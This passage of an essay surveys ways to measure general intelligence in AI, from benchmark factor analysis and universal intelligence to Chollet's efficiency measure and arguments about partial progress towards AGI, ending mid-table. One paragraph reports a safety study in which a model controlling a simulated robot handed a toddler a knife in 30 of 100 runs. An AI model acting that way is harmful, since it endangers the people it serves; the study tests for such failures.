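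Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Scores on two tests might correlate because the same data helps with both, even if a model handles them in unrelated ways. And developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, so they work on all of them at once. Removing the trend over time does not solve either problem, because a company with more data and money can still beat its rivals on every benchmark in the same month.

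Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, the number of values a model learns in training. Scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, had a mean correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for size.

Kearns also compared two statistical models. In a conventional model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In his own model, which takes size into account, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. However, his model also stretches out scores near the top and bottom of each test, and a version that did this without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the stretching rather than the inclusion of size. The fall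 in the mean correlation is better evidence for his argument, but a moderate correlation remains that size does not explain.

A link with size doesn't make the factor spurious either. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of similar models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If more computing power makes a model better at nearly everything, it is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the factor.

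Kearns's wider concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Sha and Zhao show that a benchmark's labels are a poor guide to what it measures. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, including biology and economics, but its subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. A model's biology score therefore mostly reflects its general level and very little about biology in particular. By contrast, BigCodeBench covers only practical coding but has about eight statistically significant dimensions. A capability profile that lists ten abilities may therefore measure fewer than ten distinct ones, and a test that sounds narrow may measure several.

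### One ability or many improved together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

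Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability explains them or developers improve many abilities separately. But if one ability explains them, a model that leads on today's benchmarks should also lead on abilities that nobody has tested. Otherwise, the ranking covers only the abilities developers have worked on, and a change in their priorities could reverse it.

The history of AI has examples of both general and separate abilities. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which suggests a shared ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Epoch AI considers its second component slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It considers companies' heavy spending on specialised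 training data more persuasive evidence. However, data bought for one industry might also improve models at other work.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark of an unusual task that models have not been trained on. Scores on the new benchmark should correlate with the general factor if one ability explains performance on all tasks, but only weakly or not at all if abilities are separate. However, outsiders don't know what companies have included in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models fail them, which could make weak correlations seem more common than they are.

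A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different skills and measure how much their other skills improve. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues did not run such an experiment, but it found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better than other models (a correlation of 0.44) and predict text worse (−0.50). The tuned models may have differed in other ways. But if tuning caused both differences, developers can raise one ability while lowering another, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability explaining all the scores.

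### Systems outside the sample

A general factor found among language models does not show where a Go program, a protein model or a robot controller would lie. The factor summarises how the models in a sample differ, so adding other kinds of system can change it completely. Suppose two specialists are added to the four invented models from earlier, one scoring 100 in maths and 0 in coding and the other the reverse. The correlation between maths and coding goes from 0.6 to −0.54. The first component, with 77% of the variance, is now the difference between the two scores, so it ranks systems by specialty instead of overall capability.

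The mix of models can have a similar effect even when all of them are language models. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a selection of 188 mostly well-known ones. They attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes. They also prove that if two tests have a correlation of r, any total that gives both a positive weight must have a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) or less with at least one of them. For two tests that correlate at 0.96, this limit is 0.99, so a single total can reflect both closely. For MATH and MuSR among the 188 models, it is 0.42, so any combined ranking would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

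A Go program cannot take most of these tests. Scoring it zero on them would put it at the bottom of the scale, but the scale's weights come from systems that all read and write text, and none of the tests requires playing Go. The same problem applies to protein-structure models and robot control software. Including them would require tests that every system could take, and the correlations between scores on those tests might be very different from those among language models.

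## Measures meant to apply to any kind of system

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) offered a mathematical definition of intelligence that could apply to a Go program, a language model or a person. Informally, they describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they include every environment a computer could simulate.

### Universal intelligence

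An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. At each step the environment sends it an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess with a reward for winning is one environment, and betting on coin tosses is another. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
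- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Program length depends on the computer, so K requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

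The definition can place specialists and generalists on one scale. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would rank below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

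Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If people would not, a system could exceed the human score while being unable to do most of what people do, and few would call that system AGI.

The weights also heavily favour simple environments. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but bad at simple ones would score poorly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on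 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Here are the expected rewards of two invented agents in two environments.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine used to describe it. A reference machine is like a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in a few bits, while another has to spell out the rules. Suppose system A scores 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, and system B scores 0.2 and 0.8. If the environments have complexities of 1 and 3, their weights are 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and 2⁻³ = 0.125. A's total is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625, and B's is 0.2. On a reference machine that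 swaps the two complexities, A's total is 0.1625 and B's is 0.425, so B ranks higher.

The invariance theorem states that switching reference machines changes every complexity K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any reference machine can simulate any other with a translation program. This limit does not guarantee that the order is preserved, since the swap above reverses the order by changing each complexity by only two bits. Even a short translation program of 100 bits could allow a weight to change by a factor of 2^100.

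The weights wouldn't matter if one agent did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this never happens across all computable environments. If two agents choose different actions at some point, then some environment leads them to that point, rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the other agent nothing. Another environment does the opposite. Any ranking by universal intelligence therefore depends on the weights.

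Leike and Hutter also prove that the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives a score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, but on another machine its score can be as close as we like to zero while the best agents score nearly 1.

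The proof for AIXI uses an environment designed to punish AIXI's first action. If that action is "left", the environment gives zero reward forever to any agent that starts with "left" and full reward forever to every other agent. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

### The search for a fair machine

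These theorems show that badly behaved machines exist, but not that two sensible machines would rank real systems differently. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested several learning programs on a computable version of the measure, and the results were robust to minor changes to the machine. That is encouraging, but small changes to one machine are a weak test of whether independently chosen machines would rank agents the same way.

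Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. The limit on program length would also have to be very strict, because the rigged machine above adds the equivalent of only about ten bits to each ordinary environment's program. It leaves those environments 0.1% of the weight, and 2^(−10) is about 0.001. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist.

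Symmetry between rewards and punishments rules out some of the strangest results, such as a high score for an agent that does nothing. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) considers machines on which swapping rewards and punishments leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. An agent that does nothing earns opposite totals in an environment and its reversed version, so its overall score is zero. Many machines have this symmetry, however, and the scores of agents that respond to rewards may still depend on which one is used.

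Peter Sunehag and Hutter took another approach, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes as building machines on which highly useful programs are short. Someone then has to decide which programs are useful, much as makers of ordinary benchmarks must choose weights. The search for a suitable class of machines continues, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that any such class must exclude machines that assign weights arbitrarily, as the rigged machine does.

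Some researchers avoid the problem by giving up the infinite sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum in Legg and Hutter's formula with a finite list of tasks and a chosen weight for each. The resulting measure can be used to compare very different systems, but it is an ordinary weighted benchmark.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. People navigate well in two dimensions, for example, but are effectively helpless in four. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Scores on running, swimming and other physical tests would be correlated, giving a general factor of fitness, but even a very fit person isn't adapted to the surface of Venus. He concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify the range of tasks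 it covers, and that people can currently assess intelligence only on human-relevant tasks.

Within that scope, Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- Skill is the level the system reaches after training, and value is how much that level matters on that task.
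- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that succeeds in training. It is zero if that program also works on the test.
- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the solution's information. Repeating something it already knows adds nothing.

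Here are two invented systems that reach the same skill on a task with the same generalisation difficulty.

| System | Priors | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| N | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

N needs only a third as much experience as M, but it started with most of the answer, so M is 1.75 times as efficient by Chollet's formula. A ranking that ignored prior knowledge would wrongly put N ahead.

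Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and it depends on a reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning, which the formula measures, is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence.

Chollet considers a comparison fair only if both systems can learn the same tasks and reach the same fixed level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach that level. The formula counts prior knowledge and experience in the same units, so in theory the two systems could start with different knowledge. But Chollet thinks fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems whose prior knowledge is sufficiently similar.

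Followed strictly, this advice rules out most comparisons between different kinds of system. A Go program starts with the rules of Go, a language model starts with what it learned from a vast amount of text, and a person starts with what evolution provided. The advice also requires the systems to share tasks, and the Go program can't learn to summarise a contract. The fairest comparisons are between similar systems, such as two language models trained on much the same text.

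Some systems of different kinds could still be ranked without exact measurements. If one system clearly starts with less relevant prior knowledge and also needs less experience to reach the same skill, it is the more efficient learner. But this comparison easily fails, as it does for M and N. M has less prior knowledge but N needs less experience, so they can't be ranked without measurements.

Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. They use coloured grids instead of language and assume only basic ideas of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which one theory in developmental psychology treats as innate. Developers don't see the private test puzzles. Chollet writes that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Read strictly, this rule would exclude a model trained on many similar puzzles.

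The score on the original puzzles was the share solved, with no adjustment for priors or generalisation difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency because it counts a system's actions, but the count covers only practice during the test, not what the system learned beforehand.

### Tests for people, animals and machines

The tests that psychologists use for people don't reliably measure general ability in machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. A high score suggests wider ability in a person, but these programs could do little else.

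Hernández-Orallo earlier devised the C-test, which sets the difficulty of a question by its complexity instead of by how many people get it wrong. One easy question is which letter follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the test covers only the ability to find patterns in sequences. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new C-test that uses language models as its reference.

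Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 2010 paper proposed an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system, however fast or slow. It begins with very simple environments and little time in each, then adjusts the complexity and time to suit the system. A tester can stop at any point and get a rough score, which improves with more time. The test makes three main changes to Legg and Hutter's scheme:

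1. It replaces K with a complexity measure that a computer can calculate, which adds a penalty for environments that respond slowly.
2. It excludes environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards.
3. It uses rewards from −1 to 1 and balances each environment so that acting at random earns zero on average.

In one of their examples, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. A robot that presses at random averages 0, while one that has learned to follow the white ball averages 1. A tester could give an ape the same problem with fruit as the reward.

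The test still needs a reference machine and also a suitable way for each subject to respond. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, whose limited ability to respond would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test. A low score can therefore reflect a poor interface, such as a harness that discards a model's reasoning.

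Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues broadened this work into universal psychometrics, which measures cognitive abilities in any kind of subject. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) counts groups and hybrids of people and machines among these subjects. It describes the early universal tests as a first effort that showed some of the challenges. One difficulty, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025), is that a version of the measure needed 100,000 randomly generated environments, and success in any one of them showed almost nothing about which ability the system had.

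Pereyda and Holder use existing tests instead, and give more credit for tests that are complex and unlike the others. This should reduce the extra influence a benchmark gains from being split into two similar halves. But they estimate a test's complexity from what a baseline system needs in order to do well on it, and warn that a bad choice of baseline could make the results highly inaccurate, so choosing a baseline raises much the same problem as choosing a reference machine. They tried the method only on simple domains and left large modern systems for later work.

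Other recent measures could in principle apply to any kind of system, but their results are relative to a pool of models or a domain. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), each model tries to tell itself apart from other models. A model's score is an average over the pool, so adding a new model can change it. The pool in the experiments consisted of language models. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that could apply to a paper rulebook or a neural network, but treats intelligence as always relative to a domain.

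*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) tested vision, search, recommendation and language models with its "Survival Game", which counts a system's failed attempts before it succeeds. For language, the researchers gave a model a question and the beginning of a human-written answer, then checked how well it predicted the next word. The test used the same measure for every system, but each kind of system had its own tasks. A search model that fails ten times before finding a document gets the same count as a language model that fails ten times before finding a word, even if one task is much harder.

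## Why a partly built general system may score badly

Ranking systems by their test scores assumes that a system closer to AGI will do better on the tests. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, gave a reason why it might do worse. AGI researchers could easily suggest tests for a finished AGI, such as having a robot earn a university degree on the same terms as human students. But nobody had found a convincing test for being 25%, 50% or 75% of the way there. For every proposed test, some researchers thought it captured the heart of the problem, while others thought a narrow program could pass it with tricks. Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic".

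### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from the idea that general intelligence depends on cognitive synergy, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines as a relationship in which mental processes can help each other when they get stuck. For instance, a planner facing too many possible moves might draw on a memory of past episodes to see which kinds of move have worked. Without that memory, it would stay stuck, however good it was at planning.

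Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that if a human-level system needs ten such components, a version with only eight might be severely impaired, and one with six or seven might do hardly anything. They claim only that real designs would behave roughly like this. They don't think anybody has the true list of ten, and they expect other designs could reach AGI with other parts.

Synergy alone would make progress hard to see, but it wouldn't put the wrong system on top. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger hypothesis, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. ("Tricky" is their word for a property that a small change in a system's construction can destroy.) For any given task, they suppose, somebody could build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six. These invented scores fit the hypothesis:

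| System | AGI components | Average on four known tests | Unannounced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished design | 10 of 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Bundle of four specialised programs | none | 60 | 0 |
| Coffee-making program | none | 15 | 0 |
| Nearly finished design | 8 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early design | 6 of 10 | 2 | 2 |

The coffee program scores 60 at making coffee and 0 on the other three known tests, while each of the other systems has the same score on all four. Both systems with no AGI components rank above both unfinished designs. Reporting the scores separately doesn't help, because the bundle scores higher than both unfinished designs on every known test. The scores are accurate, since the bundle can do more today, but they don't measure how much of an AGI somebody has built.

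### How well the premises hold up

The human brain offers some support for the idea that abilities depend on parts working together, though some abilities seem to need only a few parts. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the essay that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, because those areas have to work together. A rarer symptom, such as confabulation (producing false memories without meaning to), might come from damage to one small area. Michael added that when a patient has trouble planning, it is very hard to tell which process the injury has affected. Similarly, if an AI system scores low because it lacks a component, it may not be possible to tell from the score which one is missing.

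How sharply performance falls depends partly on the length of the task. Suppose each obstacle in a task requires one of the ten components, chosen at random, and the system fails if it lacks that component. A system with eight components gets past two obstacles 64% of the time (0.8²), and one with six does so 36% of the time. Over 20 obstacles, the figures are about 1% and 0.004%. A system with eight components therefore scores almost as badly on long tasks as one with six, while scores on short tasks rise more steadily as components are added. Testers could include short tasks to detect partial progress, though specialised programs probably also do best on those.

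Goertzel and Wigmore expect specialised programs to outperform partly built general systems because each component of a general system has to work with the other components as well as solve its own problem, which makes it more complicated and harder to build. They had noticed this in their own project, OpenCog, where fitting a process closely to the others took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. This is a good reason to expect specialists to arrive earlier and cost less, but a weaker reason to expect them to perform better at everything. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against the stronger claim from experiments in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best models designed for controlling robots at handling objects. If Astra doesn't count as a partly built AGI, the hypothesis doesn't apply to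 it, but testing the hypothesis would then require another way to identify partly built AGIs.

The argument also rests on the assumption that the design with six of its ten parts built is closer to AGI than the coffee program. That is true only if the completed design would be an AGI and somebody can build the four missing parts. If those four are the hard ones, the six finished parts may represent very little of the work.

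### When a small gain needs a large redesign

Richard Loosemore, who was developing his own approach to AGI, restated the problem in the comments in a way that didn't depend on the number of components. Developers who want slightly better behaviour from a system hope that a slightly different mechanism will produce it, so that a little tuning will be enough. Loosemore expected that in many cases the better behaviour would require a completely different mechanism. A team would then adjust its parameters, see no improvement and have no idea why.

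His remedy was to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had already found designs in which small changes in mechanism cause small changes in behaviour. Goertzel agreed that the difficulty exists within components as well as between them, but he was more hopeful that careful design could overcome it.

If Loosemore is right, a system that scores 90 might need a complete redesign to reach 95, while one that scores 60 might need only tuning to reach 100. For language models, the evidence so far is mostly against him. Ruan and colleagues found steady gains from computing power, and those gains came from scaling up the same mechanism. This shows that progress has been smooth so far, but it can't show that progress will continue this way to AGI.

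### The first-step fallacy

An older argument than Goertzel and Wigmore's worry about low scores for systems on the right path concerns systems that score well but may not be on a path to general intelligence at all. In Hubert Dreyfus's description, which Mitchell quotes, people assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum with AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this error the "first-step fallacy", a term Dreyfus took up. The reasoning is circular, because an improvement is a first step only if later steps lead to the destination. Dreyfus's brother gave the example of a monkey climbing a tree, which is not a first step to the moon.

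Mitchell lists three systems that people had described as steps toward general intelligence: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3. She calls it a fallacy to believe that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and agrees with Dreyfus that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle. By common sense she means basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that nobody had programmed.

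She also explains why an impressive result can mislead. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which takes acting, language and an understanding of other minds, is much harder for AI than Go. So a feat that would require general intelligence in a person may not require it in a machine. A model can also learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason and fail when conditions change.

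These arguments show that a narrow success need not be a step towards general intelligence, but they don't rule out any particular success as one. Mitchell's examples turned out differently. Nobody built a general system out of Deep Blue, but developers kept GPT-3's basic method of learning to predict text, added further training, and produced successors that can do far more kinds of work. In 2020, calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was a guess, just as calling Deep Blue one was. The guess about GPT-3 looks much better now because of what developers built afterwards, and GPT-3's scores at the time could not have shown whether it was right.

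### Replies to the argument

Russell Wallace replied to Goertzel on an AGI mailing list that a single test is of little use because AGI is about performing well in general. He recommended a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel objected that weighting the tasks differently would put different systems first, and that a collection of specialised programs would beat any general system that wasn't already rather advanced.

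Goertzel thought it more promising to give systems a wide variety of tasks that no competitor knew in advance, and to watch the systems learn them. ARC-AGI-3, with its hidden games, applies the same idea to one kind of task. In the table, the bundle scores below the unfinished designs only on the unannounced test. But Goertzel predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on this test too until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump. If so, the test would reveal the bundle's lack of generality but would give little evidence about which unfinished design was further along.

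Loosemore suggested asking how a system had acquired its skills. A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house would interest him only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel answered that somebody could program the skills in advance and have the system reveal them gradually. That trick would fool an observer who saw only the system's behaviour, but not one who could inspect the code and training records.

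A more serious worry is that developers could use this argument to defend any project, however poor its results. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, because two-thirds of an AGI may be of as little use as two-thirds of a brain. They insist that they would love to have a good measure and aren't trying to avoid tests, and there is no reason to doubt them, but the developers of a hopeless design could make the same argument every year.

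Developers who rely on this explanation should therefore have other evidence that their components are useful. If synergy is real, connecting a new component should help the existing ones solve problems they couldn't solve before. Developers can check this by connecting and disconnecting components. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* expresses synergy as an inequality between the resources needed for different ways of reaching a result. One aim is to evaluate how much synergy a design allows.

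Language models are the most damaging counterexample, because they improved visibly long before anyone had a complete AGI. GPT-5's AGI Score was far higher than GPT-4's, and its zero for memory storage did not stop it from getting full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. (The comparison with ten components is loose, since the AGI Score counts things a system can do and Goertzel and Wigmore were counting parts of a design.)

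In a comment under the 2011 essay, Josh Jordan asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, wasn't a good measure of progress towards AGI. Goertzel replied that people would make small gains by tinkering with existing compressors, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that intermediate progress might not be feasible. Language models have since made a great deal of intermediate progress by learning to predict text, a problem equivalent to compressing it.

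Whether a language model is only an enormous bundle of narrow skills, as a defender of the 2011 argument could still say, depends on what "narrow" means. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that usually needs some human reprogramming when its task or context changes a little, and says that every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently. A model that takes on a new task from written instructions doesn't fit that description well, though it may still fail on tasks very different from anything in its training.

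### What happened to the four tests of 2011

Goertzel and Wigmore named four practical tests of partial progress. They wrote that the only way to learn which of them narrow methods could pass was for many people to try very hard over a long time. Fifteen years later, these were the results:

| Test | Passed by December 2026? | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee in a strange house | Apparently not | Household robots come closest |
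| Answer questions about a story | Yes for text, less clearly for video | General-purpose language models |
| Pass an elementary school reading curriculum | Probably, but not as a formal test | General-purpose language models |
| Learn an arbitrary video game | Only for simple puzzle games | General-purpose language models in a harness |

Reading tests show why the type of system matters. According to Mitchell, the best machines had by 2021 beaten human scores on well-known reading benchmarks, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. She argued that these benchmarks tested only very limited versions of reading and that models could do well through shortcuts, as sceptics in 2011 had feared. GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing in 2025 are harder to dismiss, because the same model also did well in several unrelated areas. But the 2011 versions of the story and school tests included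 videos and picture books, and GPT-5 was much weaker at visual processing. Later models may do better, but nobody seems to have tested one on a whole school reading curriculum.

The closest result for video games is GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark's simple puzzles cover a small part of what "an arbitrary video game" suggests. A fast game with a large three-dimensional world would require different abilities.

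The coffee test requires a robot to find the machine, work out its buttons and locate the coffee. In September 2026, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robotics company Figure, announced that its robot was doing tasks in 30 rented homes without any new training. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, describes the robot as doing housework with almost no problems. This was the company's own demonstration, and it didn't establish that the robot could make coffee. Apple's HALO system, which trained in 1,000 virtual homes, had a 91% success rate in real homes it hadn't seen before, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). But robots that could fold a single towel were still news in December, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels*.

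A robot could also get partway through the coffee test by rehearsal. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Training like this may produce a robot that pours very well but cannot operate an unfamiliar machine.

General-purpose models have largely passed the tests that involve reading or puzzles, but no system has yet passed the test that needs a body. These results count against the prediction that simple specialised programs would win every time. They fit Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks much better, since people find making coffee easier than most of what language models now do.

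### Whether language models are on a route to AGI

The best-known sceptic about language models is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. He now runs AMI, a company that builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than a model learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In late November he repeated that training on written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆*, 2026).

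LeCun's argument is strongest against systems that learn only from text, and the leading models no longer do. Models such as Claude also take in images, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning. The evidence from robots can support either side. Astra's success at handling objects suggests that a general-purpose model can transfer what it knows to the physical world. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but in the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is little guide to ordinary use. LeCun would still expect the models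 to do worse in simulation than in text.

Khoja and Hiscott took nearly the opposite view in their 2025 forecast, which expressed faith in routine engineering. Greg Brockman went further in his September 2026 remarks about Astra, reported by Fried. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay from Google DeepMind, begins with a section on "the continuum of general intelligence" and includes scaling up models and data among four paths from AGI to superintelligence. This doesn't directly contradict Mitchell, because a continuum among general systems need not include narrow ones. But anyone who extends it back to today's models has to explain why those models belong on it.

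According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, used to put AGI at least five to ten years away, but shortened this to three to five years early in 2026 and to two to three in October. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. Hassabis regards high scores on fixed benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench as narrow optimisation. He prefers an "Einstein test", in which a system receives only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and has to work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905 unaided. Existing models can't take this test fairly, because their training data includes those discoveries. The test also has the weakness that Goertzel and Wigmore described, since it could identify a finished AGI but would give little information about a partly built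 one.

程 writes that the computer scientist Andrew Ng told interviewers he didn't know when AGI would come, but that current benchmarks could not determine whether it had. LeCun's best case was that within five years there might be proof of being on the right path. An early world model from AMI might therefore score far below Astra on every benchmark, and LeCun could still consider it closer to AGI without contradicting himself. Astra's higher scores would not prove him wrong. Such a model would be a real example of the "early design" in the invented table.

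### What a claim about the route needs

In the 2011 discussion, Goertzel accepted that people who work within one approach can measure their progress, though the measure deserves only as much confidence as the approach. He thought the hard problem was measuring progress purely by what a system accomplishes, without considering its internals or the principles behind it. Progress within an approach therefore depends on how much of the design is complete and how likely the completed design is to work, and test scores alone don't measure either. Suppose one team has built eight of the ten parts of a design with a 10% chance of working, and a rival has built three of the ten parts of a design with a 60% chance. The second team is more likely to have made any progress towards AGI, even though the first is closer to finishing its design.

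Better evidence about that chance would come from conflicting predictions by rival views, made before anyone knows the results. Khoja and Hiscott's list is useful for this because it separates the scores that routine engineering should raise from those it shouldn't. To test LeCun's position, researchers could train one copy of a model on more text and another on the same amount of video, then give both unfamiliar household problems. If the text-trained copy improved just as much, LeCun's argument would be much weaker. If only the video-trained copy improved, adding more text would look like a poor route to AGI, even if it kept raising scores on written tests.

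It also matters how a system gets its results. Two robots might make equally good coffee with the same machine, one because workers had guided it through using that machine thousands of times and the other because it had worked out what the buttons do. They would get the same score on that machine, but the first would probably do worse on a different one.

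## Comparing systems by profiles of separate abilities

Testers can measure each of a system's current abilities separately and publish the scores without a total, even if they don't know which design will lead to AGI. The main proposal of this kind is the cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

The framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties. The last two in the table are composites, which draw on several of the others.

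| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer commands |
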